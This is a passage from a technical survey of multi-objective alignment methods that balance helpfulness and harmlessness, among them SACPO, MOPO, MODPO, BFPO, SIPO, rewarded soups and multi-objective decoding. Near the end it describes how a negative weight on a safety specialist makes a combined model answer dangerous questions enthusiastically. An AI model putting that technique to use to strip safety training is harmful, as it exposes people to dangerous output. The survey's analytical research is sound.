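The exponential in the solution also splits into two factors. With $g=-c$ as the safety score,

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}_{\propto\;\pi_r(y)}\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{g(y)}{\beta/\lambda}\Big)$$

The first factor is, up to a constant, the policy $\pi_r$ that maximizes helpfulness alone. The whole expression is then the optimal policy for safety alone, with $\pi_r$ as the reference and a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this result in a method called SACPO, which aligns the model to helpfulness with penalty $\beta$, then aligns the resulting model to safety with penalty $\beta/\lambda$.

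In theory the order of the stages makes no difference. Each stage can have its own dataset, so no response needs labels for both dimensions. Each stage can also have its own loss, such as DPO or KTO, which uses single responses labeled good or bad. The second stage needs a value for λ, which a developer could get from Huang and colleagues' calculation or by trying several values.

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the second stage may undo part of the first. Two-stage training reduced helpfulness in the Llama 3 experiment by Huang, Lin and colleagues described earlier, and it is unclear whether SACPO's penalty rule would have prevented this. A strict limit also means a large λ and therefore a small penalty in the second stage, and DPO is most prone to over-optimization when the penalty is small.

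### Setting limits directly from pairs

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain et al., 2025) states the limits as win rates. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to a response from a fixed comparison policy on the main dimension, and let $q_j(y)$ be the same probability on secondary dimension $j$. The paper's method, MOPO, maximizes the average of $p$, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average of each $q_j$ at or above a threshold $b_j$. For example, a harmlessness threshold of 0.6 requires the model to win at least 60% of the harmlessness comparisons.

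The solution has the familiar exponential form:

$$\rho_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y)+\sum_j\lambda_j q_j(y)}{\beta}-1\Big)$$

MOPO trains on a fixed set of labeled pairs and never samples from the policy. Each step has three parts:

1. **Lower bound.** Estimate a pessimistic value for each secondary win rate. This is the lowest value that any reweighting of the data within a small KL distance would give, which allows for errors from limited data.
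2. **Weights.** Raise $\lambda_j$ if the pessimistic value is below $b_j$, and lower it otherwise.
3. **Policy.** Compute $\rho_\lambda$ for the responses in the batch and raise their log-probabilities in proportion to it.

The λ's still change throughout training, but their update uses the formula for $\rho_\lambda$, so it can be computed before the policy has adapted to the current λ's.

However, the formula's derivation leaves out the requirement that the policy's probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1, λ = 0 and a $p$ of 0.5 for every response, each ratio is $e^4\approx 55$ when it should be 1. The estimated win rate on a secondary dimension, before the pessimistic adjustment, is then also about 55 times too large, so it could pass any threshold and λ would stay at zero. Dividing the ratios by their average would fix this, and the implementation may do so.

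At regular intervals, MOPO also replaces the reference with a recent version of the policy and resets each threshold $b_j$ to a fixed fraction of what that version achieved. This saves the developer from choosing $b_j$ but weakens the guarantee. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy falls to the threshold before each reset, the threshold after ten resets is about 35% of its original value.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives normalized scores averaged over five runs, with the main dimension first and the limited one second:

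| Method | Helpful / harmless | Humorous / harmless | No hallucination / faithful | Preferred / faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a weighted sum (MODPO) | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.31 / 0.30 |
| DPO on pairs where both dimensions agree | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.31 / 0.34 |
| RiC (target scores in the prompt) | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.39 / 0.36 |
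| PARM (a reward model that takes weights and steers generation) | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| MOPO | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.45 |

MOPO beat both versions of DPO on all eight scores. On the first task, its leads over the weighted sum were nearly three standard errors. It beat PARM on five scores, tied on one and lost on two, and none of its leads exceeded about 1.3 standard errors.

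With three dimensions and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 versus 0.31) and humor (0.22 versus 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 versus 0.23). PARM's three scores are closer together, although Agnihotri and colleagues call MOPO's trade-off the most balanced.

### What a limit on average harm allows

The main objection to all these methods is that a low average cost can hide rare, severe harm. In Safe RLHF's second and third rounds, the limit on average cost was −3. Nine very safe responses with a cost of −5 and one harmful response with a cost of +15 would meet this limit exactly.

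Under a limit on average harm, the optimal policy allows harm where it adds the most helpfulness. Suppose two prompts are equally common and a harmful answer to either has a harm score of 1. The harmful answer adds 3 points of helpfulness on the first prompt and 1 point on the second. With a limit of 0.5 and a negligible KL penalty, the policy always gives the harmful answer to the first prompt and always refuses the second. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation", in which some responses become too restrictive while others remain unsafe.

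The exponential form of the solution offers some protection. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, one extra unit of cost makes a response about 22,000 times less likely relative to an equally helpful one. If the cost model measured severity accurately, the worst responses would almost disappear. But a gap between Bradley-Terry scores reflects how consistently judges rank one response above another. Judges may agree equally often that shoplifting advice and instructions for a mass poisoning are each worse than a refusal, so the cost model can give both similar costs.

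Peng and colleagues respond by limiting the harm on each prompt separately. Their training penalizes only violations, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset an unsafe answer to another. In the example with ten responses, if each answers a different prompt, the average violation is 1.5 even though the average harm is −3. They report that the method improved safety across nearly all prompts and outperformed strong baselines. However, a limit on each prompt's average can still allow one dangerous answer among many refusals to the same prompt.

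Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the cost of every response to at most zero. They limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee safety for every possible response. Like the threshold rule described earlier, a limit on each response can favor the partial answer.

A limit on the tail is less strict than that. It caps the average harm among the worst responses, such as the worst 1%. For the worst share α, this average (the conditional value at risk) equals

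$$\min_t\Big\{\,t+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,c-t)\big]\Big\}$$

The Lagrangian then puts no penalty on harm below $t$ and multiplies the penalty on harm above it by $1/\alpha$, so the same training methods apply with a modified penalty. The difficulty is getting enough data, since only about one response in a hundred carries information about the worst 1%. Dai and colleagues took their constrained formulation from a 2017 paper by Chow and colleagues on limits of this kind, but limited only the average harm.

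Even a limit on the average may fail to hold after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF and points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit. Such guarantees require a lot of data when harm is rare. If people check $n$ responses and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about $3/n$, so showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses with no harmful ones among them.

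Models can also cause harm during training. Some methods that learn without a reward model make small random changes to the policy and ask people to compare the resulting responses, so people see output from policies that nobody has checked. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training, including these altered ones, to meet all the harmlessness limits, and gives an algorithm that meets this requirement with high probability.

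## Training directly on pairs that disagree across dimensions

With reward models, developers can add the scores for different dimensions or put a limit on one of them. DPO instead trains on pairs labeled with the preferred response, and labels for different dimensions can conflict. If response A is more helpful and response B is safer, A is preferred in a helpfulness dataset and B in a safety dataset. Training on both datasets raises the probability of A relative to B in some steps and lowers it in others.

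### What DPO learns from a contradictory pair

Let $d$ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety $1-w$, the combined DPO loss on the pair is

$$-w\log\sigma(d)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of the loss is $\sigma(d)-w$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=w$. With equal weights, the minimum is at $d=0$, where the policy keeps the reference's odds between A and B. Such a pair acts as an extra penalty for moving away from the reference.

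With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the loss is lowest at $d=0.85$, whether A is slightly or vastly more helpful. If many judges label similar pairs, how often they agree reflects the size of a difference, but the loss averages those frequencies instead of the underlying rewards. Suppose A is 4 points more helpful and 1 point less safe. Judges prefer A 98% of the time for helpfulness and 27% of the time for safety. The average is 63%, which gives $d=0.51$, while the equally weighted sum of the rewards would give 1.5.

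How often dimensions conflict depends heavily on how conflicts are counted. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that helpfulness and harmlessness disagreed on 53.8% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. In HelpSteer, 11.9% of pairs had a conflict when three dimensions were compared, and 17.9% when five were. Liu and Yan (2026) counted conflicts in only 2.5% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, but they treated a tie on safety as agreement.

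Li and colleagues also trained on equal-sized subsets with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% conflicting pairs. More conflict gave a worse Pareto front on both datasets they tried. At 90%, DPO soups, which trains one model per dimension and averages their weights, did hardly better than the model before preference training. With almost opposite labels, the two models' weights probably moved in nearly opposite directions, so averaging cancelled most of what they had learned.

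The subsets with less conflict also had a drawback, because changing the weights then moved the scores over a narrower range. We would expect this, since if two dimensions agree on every pair, their datasets are identical and contain no information about how to trade one against the other.

### MODPO: verdicts on one dimension, scores on the others

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, avoid the contradiction by taking verdicts from a single dimension and scores from the rest. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), starts from the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards, solved for the reward as in ordinary DPO:

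$$\sum_j w_j r_j(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Moving every dimension except $k$ to the right-hand side and dividing by $w_k$ gives

$$r_k(y)=\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k}w_j r_j(y)+\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log Z$$

The last term is the same for both responses and cancels, so the loss on a pair labeled for dimension $k$ is

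$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big]-\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\big[r_j(y_w)-r_j(y_l)\big]\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with a rescaled β and a margin, which comes from reward models for the other dimensions.

In one example, a pair is labeled for helpfulness, the preferred answer is 2 points less safe, β = 0.1, and the two dimensions have equal weights. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the log-ratios are zero. The margin term is $-\tfrac{1}{0.5}\times 0.5\times(-2)=+2$, so the argument of the sigmoid starts at +2 instead of 0. The factor that scales the gradient towards the preferred answer is then $\sigma(-2)\approx 0.12$, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer were 2 points safer, the factor would be 0.88.

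The weight also changes the scale of each step. MODPO multiplies the push by $\beta/w_k=0.2$, while DPO multiplies it by 0.1, so a push about a quarter the size of DPO's produces a step about half the size of DPO's on the less safe answer.

MODPO still pushes towards the less safe answer, however weakly. Reversing the direction requires some verdicts that favour the safer answer. If the less safe answer is only 1 point more helpful, 27% of judges will prefer the safer one, and each of their verdicts pushes towards it by 0.88. Averaged over all verdicts, the push is 0.24 towards the safer answer and 0.09 towards the more helpful one, so the safer answer gains. With only one verdict per pair, the policy has to learn to favour the safer answer from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

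The method needs comparisons on at least one dimension and a scoring function, such as a trained reward model or a set of rules, for each of the others. It keeps every pair labeled for dimension $k$. The choice of $k$ matters, though, because the margin is divided by $w_k$. If the pairs are labeled for helpfulness, and the weights are 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on safety, an error of 1 point in the safety model's score shifts the argument of the sigmoid by 9.

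Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, taking the margin from harmlessness and the preference labels from helpfulness. In a controlled version, they used two reward models to relabel the pairs and later score the results. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. MODPO was generally stronger on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning was slightly stronger on harmlessness. MODPO also did better than DPO soups and than training on the sum of the two DPO losses.

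On questions about Wikipedia passages, MODPO beat reinforcement learning in all three pairings of overall preference with relevance, factuality or completeness. The evaluation used the same reward models that reinforcement learning had optimized, which should have favored reinforcement learning. Its loss suggests that the optimization went badly. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the gradients were noisy because the rewards take only a few discrete values.

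The reported training time per model is 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning, and 9.4 on question answering, compared with 34.0. These figures exclude the time spent training the reward models for the margin, which can be reused for every weighting. The comparison is also with reinforcement learning as it was in 2023, before GRPO reduced the compute it needs, so the ratio of about 3.5 is weak evidence about current methods.

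Because MODPO optimizes a weighted sum, it can't favor the partial answer in the earlier example over both the full answer and the refusal.

### Reordering pairs by safety labels

Kim and colleagues' SafeDPO keeps every pair but reverses some preference labels. It needs a helpfulness comparison for each pair and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response (*Suan*, 2026). If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, which discards the helpfulness comparison for that pair. It also adds a safety margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. *BSO* (2026) describes this margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

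Liu and Yan tested SafeDPO with response length or correctness as the criterion in place of safety, and it met the criterion but followed the preference less closely. On HelpSteer2, the expected length fell by 132 characters, and the probability of the preferred response fell from 0.454 to 0.437. The preferred response is the longer one in 57% of pairs, so a rule that always puts shorter length first will tend to make preferred responses less likely. The tests don't show how SafeDPO performs on safety, its intended use.

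Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, use the same labels to set a target for each pair. Their method, BFPO, minimizes the squared difference between the pair's log-ratio gap (more helpful response minus less helpful one) and a target divided by τ, their symbol for the KL coefficient. The targets are:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
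|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

If both responses are unsafe, BFPO favors the less helpful one, on the assumption that detailed harmful instructions are worse than vague ones. It treats mild and severe harm alike because its safety labels are binary.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, before they subtract 0.5 from every target, the rule is equivalent to RLHF with the reward $(s+\bar s)(h+\tfrac12)$. Here $s$ is the probability that a response is safe, $\bar s$ is the policy's average safety, and $h$ is the probability that the response is the more helpful one in a comparison. If we treat the scores in our example as these probabilities and set $\bar s$ to 0.5, the partial answer gets the highest reward, 0.81, while the full answer and the refusal both get 0.75. Subtracting 0.5 from the targets changes the first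 factor to $s+\bar s-1$, and the refusal then gets a higher reward (0.25) than the partial answer (−0.09).

The equivalence also requires that a response's chance of winning a helpfulness comparison doesn't depend on whether the other response is safe. This condition fails when most safe responses are refusals, which are easy to beat on helpfulness.

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, treating all its responses as safe, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Helpfulness is the AlpacaEval 2 score, and harmlessness is the share of harmless responses to prompts that try to elicit harm, both in percent:

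| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0 | 62.9 |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3 | 96.9 |
| DPO, both datasets mixed | 14.7 | 39.7 |
| IPO, both datasets mixed | 13.2 | 89.8 |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2 |
| BFPO without the shift or balanced batches | 15.6 | 88.8 |

Most of the improvement over DPO on mixed data came from switching to IPO, which uses a squared loss with one fixed target. BFPO added 5.4 points of harmlessness, apparently because it subtracts 0.5 from the targets and draws equal batches from the two datasets. Without these changes, BFPO was no more harmless than IPO but was more helpful, so the safety-dependent targets may instead have reduced how much helpfulness the model lost in safety training.

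In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the already trained Zephyr-7B on 1,500 prompts to which it had given harmful responses. A classifier supplied the safety labels and a ranking model supplied the helpfulness labels, so the experiment needed no hand labeling. Harmlessness rose from 62.9% to 88.8% with BFPO and to 74.4% with DPO. Helpfulness was 14.4 with BFPO and 13.1 with DPO. The paper lists the same helpfulness score for all three baselines in this experiment, which may be a copying error.

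### Dropping conflicting pairs or reducing their weight

The simplest remedy is to keep only pairs on which the dimensions agree. This requires a preference label or score on every dimension for every pair, and it would discard more than half of BeaverTails. Adding dimensions excludes more pairs, since a single disagreement rules a pair out. In the experiments with MOPO, the constrained method from the previous section, DPO on agreeing pairs scored about the same as MODPO.

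Liu and Yan measured what happens between dropping conflicting pairs and keeping them at full weight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HelpSteer2, where people's preference for a response often conflicts with a wish for short ones:

| Average weight of conflicting pairs | Change in expected length (characters) | Probability of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.454 |
| 0 (dropped) | −46 | 0.489 |
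| 0.3 | −30 | 0.532 |
| 0.5 | −15 | 0.550 |
| 0.7 | −5 | 0.560 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | +20 | 0.566 |

A weight of 0.7 kept about 95% of the gain in the last column without making responses longer. Dropping the conflicting pairs kept 31% of it, and only 7% on a math dataset where the preferred answer was wrong in 71% of pairs. Part of this shortfall arises because the measure includes the conflicting pairs, so a model that never trained on them will tend to score worse. Both columns measure the probabilities the model assigns to the two responses in each training pair, not the text it would write.

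Their method, CoDPO, computes the weight in advance. It adds up how much better the preferred responses are on the criterion in the agreeing pairs, then divides that by the total amount by which they are worse in the conflicting pairs. If the agreeing pairs gain 480 points in total and the conflicting pairs lose 600, the conflicting pairs get an average weight of 0.8, with the most severe conflicts weighted least. CoDPO leaves the data unchanged if the ratio is 1 or more, which happens exactly when preferred responses are on average at least as good on the criterion as rejected ones. Anyone can check this condition without the theory.

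CoDPO then adds a margin proportional to the gap on the criterion, as MODPO does, and increases that margin if the policy drifts towards worse responses. In the main comparison on HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO increased the expected length by 59 characters and CoDPO increased it by 19. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table above, where ordinary DPO increased length by 20 characters and a similar weight on conflicting pairs shortened it by 5, so the size of CoDPO's benefit is uncertain. When a language model compared answers from CoDPO and ordinary DPO, 75.5% of the comparisons were ties, CoDPO won 14.1% and ordinary DPO won 10.5%.

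In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found clearer harm from excluding conflicting pairs. They trained three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on fresh responses to prompts from three datasets. Replacing the conflicting pairs with agreeing ones, while keeping the number of labels the same, lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

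This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who got better Pareto fronts with fewer conflicting pairs. The labels may explain the difference. Li and colleagues labeled every pair on both dimensions, so many of the opposing updates cancelled out. Vu and colleagues request one label at a time and can label a pair on only one dimension, in which case there is no second label to oppose the first.

Their theoretical argument for keeping conflicting pairs is weaker. They point out that a policy can't agree with both dimensions on such a pair, so at least one label will always produce an update. But that update isn't necessarily useful, because at the minimum of the combined loss in our first example, each label still produces an update and the two cancel.

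### Writing a response that wins on both dimensions

Li and colleagues propose to replace the contradiction with a new response C that beats both A and B on every dimension. The policy can then learn to prefer C to each of them without any conflict. Their method, SIPO, has the model write C itself:

1. Train one DPO model per dimension on the original pairs.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt by combining these models' next-token predictions under different weights.
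3. Have the combined model criticize each response and revise it.
4. Keep a revised response only if every DPO model, and several weight averages of them, score it above both original responses. If several pass, choose the one with the highest average.
5. Fine-tune each DPO model to prefer the new response to both originals.

SIPO needs a preference label on each dimension for the original pairs, but no further human labels. Its last step doesn't use those original labels and can't train on prompts where no response passes the filter.

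On BeaverTails, SIPO improved on the baselines, which included MODPO, by an average of 2.1 points in helpfulness reward and 3.0 points in harmlessness reward. The filter mattered more than the revision step. On pairs without conflicts, SIPO did not improve results and sometimes did worse than combining the DPO models' predictions without further training.

The new responses didn't fully meet their definition. On BeaverTails, separate reward models scored them as much more harmless than the originals, but 0.4 points less helpful on average than the responses people had preferred for helpfulness. The filter relies on the DPO models' scores, which were evidently too high for some responses. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored higher on both correctness and verbosity, though these two conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do, and a model can raise verbosity just by writing more.

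SIPO can do little about the sharpest conflicts. Suppose the original pair is a full answer scoring (1, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness and a refusal scoring (0, 1). A new response would have to exceed 1 on both dimensions, so the filter would reject a partial answer scoring (0.4, 0.4). A less strict filter could accept such compromises, or developers could rewrite the prompt so that a helpful and harmless answer exists.

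### Labeling new pairs during training

All the methods so far except Vu and colleagues' start from a fixed set of pairs. In multi-objective online DPO, a 2025 method, the current policy generates new responses throughout training, and reward models score them on every dimension. The response with the higher weighted total is labeled as preferred, so DPO trains on one label per pair even when the dimensions disagree.

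A threshold rule like the one Huang, Lin and colleagues used could replace the weighted sum, since it would also give one verdict per pair. But a verdict alone omits the size of the difference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3.

This approach needs no labeled pairs during training but depends on a good reward model for every dimension. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), which studied training on one reward, recommends online training when a strong reward model or a reliable way to check answers is available. If developers must learn the reward from a preference dataset, the quality of online training depends critically on the learned reward model. With several dimensions, one poor reward model could be enough to train the policy toward worse responses.

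Vu and colleagues address the cost of labels instead. Their method, OGC-DPO, treats each combination of a pair and a dimension as a separate candidate for labeling. It selects the candidates whose labels are expected to change the policy most, and avoids those that resemble earlier selections on the same dimension. If the policy gives responses A and B equal chances of being preferred, while small helper models predict a 90% preference for A on helpfulness and 55% on harmlessness, OGC-DPO will usually select the helpfulness label.

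Each run had six rounds of 300 labels, with reward models answering the questions. These are the average rewards for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Random questions | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | 9.37 | 10.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 79.69 | 80.01 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 69.46 | 69.55 |

OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but its leads on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer were small. On PKU-SafeRLHF with this model, two earlier methods for choosing questions did worse than random choice because they raised harmlessness but lowered helpfulness. The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results, and the reported error bars cover repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs.

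Vu and colleagues compared only ways of choosing questions, and Liu and Yan compared only methods for fixed datasets, so neither group tested whether collecting new pairs works better than repairing the old ones with MODPO, BFPO or SIPO.

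## Serving many weightings from one system

A weighting assigns a weight to each preference, such as 70% to helpfulness and 30% to harmlessness. A tutor for children and an assistant for security researchers need different weightings, and so do different users. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same need in Amazon's product search, where priorities vary by type of query and changing the weights usually means retraining.

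Training one model per weighting becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. If weights vary in steps of 10%, there are 11 weightings of two dimensions, 66 of three and 1,001 of five. Developers can instead train one specialist model per dimension, then average the specialists' parameters or combine their predictions during generation. They can also train a single model that takes the weighting as an input.

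### Averaging the specialists' parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune several copies of one model, each on its own reward. For a requested weighting $w$, they average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(w)=\sum_j w_j\,\theta_j$$

The result is a single model of the usual size, and changing the weighting requires no further training. SALSA also uses averaging to build its reference model, but here the averaged model is the one people use.

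The method relies on linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_k$, the averaged model should satisfy

$$R_k\Big(\sum_j w_j\theta_j\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_j w_j\,R_k(\theta_j)$$

The right-hand side is the average score from picking a specialist at random for each prompt, with probabilities $w_j$. The condition therefore requires only that averaging be at least as good as random choice. Rame and colleagues also need the stronger assumption that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front.

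A toy model with two parameters can meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists differ by 1 in each parameter, and each reward falls with the squared distance from its own specialist. Helpfulness is nine times as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second, and harmlessness is the reverse. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
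|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 0 | −10 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −10 | 0 |
| Random choice between them | −5 | −5 |
| Averaged parameters | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Best possible model | −0.9 | −0.9 |

In the best model, each parameter is 90% of the way towards the specialist whose reward is more sensitive to it. Averaging can't do this because it applies the same proportions to both parameters. Rame and colleagues prove that averaging is nearly optimal, but their proof covers only quadratic rewards like these. They argue that treating rewards as quadratic is reasonable when the specialists stay close together.

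Linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch because their parameters don't correspond. A shared starting point helps but doesn't guarantee connectivity. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives counterexamples. In one, two specialists behave identically but have opposite signs in two matrices that an attention layer multiplies together, so averaging sets both matrices to zero, much as in the earlier example with two hidden units. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to flip signs like this.

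In Rame and colleagues' tests with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, averaging two specialists did about as well as separate runs on mixed rewards. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news summaries and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while separate runs scored 0.340 and 1.186. These tests were fairly easy because the rewards measured summary quality and faithfulness. Lee and colleagues later found that a similar pair of reward models ranked responses almost independently, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness rewards usually disagreed.

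*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied averaging to individual users' preferences. They trained a specialist for each side of three choices: simple or expert, brief or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. Six training runs cover all eight combinations, because each combination is an average of one specialist from each choice. With ten such choices, 20 runs would cover 1,024 combinations.

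They compared this with a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences stated in the prompt. GPT-4 preferred the averaged models in 53.0% of comparisons, excluding ties, but human judges preferred the single model in 56.2%. With at most 400 comparisons, GPT-4's result is no more than 1.2 standard errors from 50%, and the human result no more than 2.5. The human judgments are the better evidence, though not strong evidence, and they favor the single model.

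### Multiplying the specialists' token probabilities

Averaging the specialists' parameters roughly averages their predictions when the parameters are close together. In Rame and colleagues' image-captioning tests, averaging the predictions directly worked better, but it doubled the computation needed for generation because both models had to run.

Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), also keeps the specialists separate. If each specialist is exactly optimal for its reward, with the same β and starting model, the identity derived earlier gives the optimal policy for any weighting:

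$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\prod_j \pi_j(y)^{w_j}$$

This rule is exact for whole responses, but normalizing it requires summing over every possible response. MOD instead applies the rule one token at a time. For each possible next token, it raises each specialist's probability to the power of that specialist's weight and multiplies the results. It then picks the token with the highest product.

The exact probability of the next token $s$, given the text so far $y_{<t}$, contains another factor:

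$$\pi^*(s\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;\prod_j\pi_j(s\mid y_{<t})^{w_j}\;\cdot\;F(y_{<t},s),\qquad F(y_{<t},s)=\sum_z\prod_j\pi_j(z\mid y_{<t},s)^{w_j}$$

Here $z$ runs over every way the response could continue. $F$ equals one if the specialists agree completely about what comes next, and it shrinks as they disagree more. MOD leaves $F$ out, so it doesn't avoid openings that the specialists would continue in incompatible ways.

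Suppose both specialists use one opening 49% of the time and another 51% of the time. After the first opening, both give the same balanced answer. After the second, the helpfulness specialist gives a full answer 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, and the harmlessness specialist does the opposite. With equal weights, the probabilities are:

| Response | Exact for whole responses | Token by token |
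|---|---|---|
| First opening, balanced answer | 83% | 49% |
| Second opening, full answer | 9% | 25.5% |
| Second opening, refusal | 9% | 25.5% |

Always picking the most likely token is even worse, because it chooses the second opening every time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality.

They also bound the loss from imperfect specialists. If each specialist's log-probability for every response is within $\mathcal{L}$ of its optimal value, and the KL divergence from the starting model to each specialist is at most $C$, the shortfall is at most $2e^C\mathcal{L}$. The exponential factor is unnecessary, because the combined policy's log-probabilities are within $2\mathcal{L}$ of the optimum and the shortfall is β times a KL divergence, so it can't exceed $2\beta\mathcal{L}$. Even this bound is loose for long text, since an average error of 0.05 per token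 adds up to 10 over 200 tokens. Neither bound covers the error from leaving out $F$.

MOD did better than parameter averaging at combining three Llama-2-7B specialists in helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Its overall reward was 12.8% higher with equal weights, and it had the better Pareto front for every pair of these dimensions. Separate training runs on mixed rewards balanced harmlessness with humor better than MOD did, and MODPO did slightly better than MOD on a safety dataset. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure how far MOD moved from the starting model, so some of its gain over averaging may come from moving further.

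MOD needs specialists that share a tokenizer, but they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one on general feedback:

| Model | Reasoning | School math | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
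| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| MOD, about a third each | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| MOD, 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

The 75% mixture improved on the coding model in every column but scored lower on math than both larger models. The mixture with roughly equal weights scored lower on coding than any single model, so a specialist's skill doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to its weight.

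The weights can also be negative as long as they sum to one. With a weight of 5 on a helpfulness specialist and −4 on a safety specialist, the harmlessness reward was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness specialist alone. The combined model gave enthusiastic answers to dangerous questions. Anyone with access to both models' token probabilities can therefore use a safety-trained model to make another model less safe. Averaging the models' parameters with the same weights produced only a single repeated word.

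### One model that takes the weighting as input

A single policy $\pi(y\mid x,w)$ can also learn to respond to the weighting itself. Training draws weightings from some distribution $p$ and maximizes the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_j w_j\,r_j(x,y)\Big]$$

usually with a KL penalty. Unlike the two methods above, this trains the model on the intermediate weightings that people will request.

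The simplest place to put the weighting is the prompt. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), one of the methods compared with MOPO earlier, scores existing responses on every dimension, writes these scores rather than a weighting into the prompts, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the responses. A user can then ask for high scores, but someone has to convert the requested weighting into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward. Directional Preference Alignment, another method from 2024, puts the weighting itself in the prompt. Both methods need reward models.

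Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, build the weighting into the model's parameters. They add a small trained change to each weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W(w)=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top+s\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,u_{k+j}v_{k+j}^\top$$

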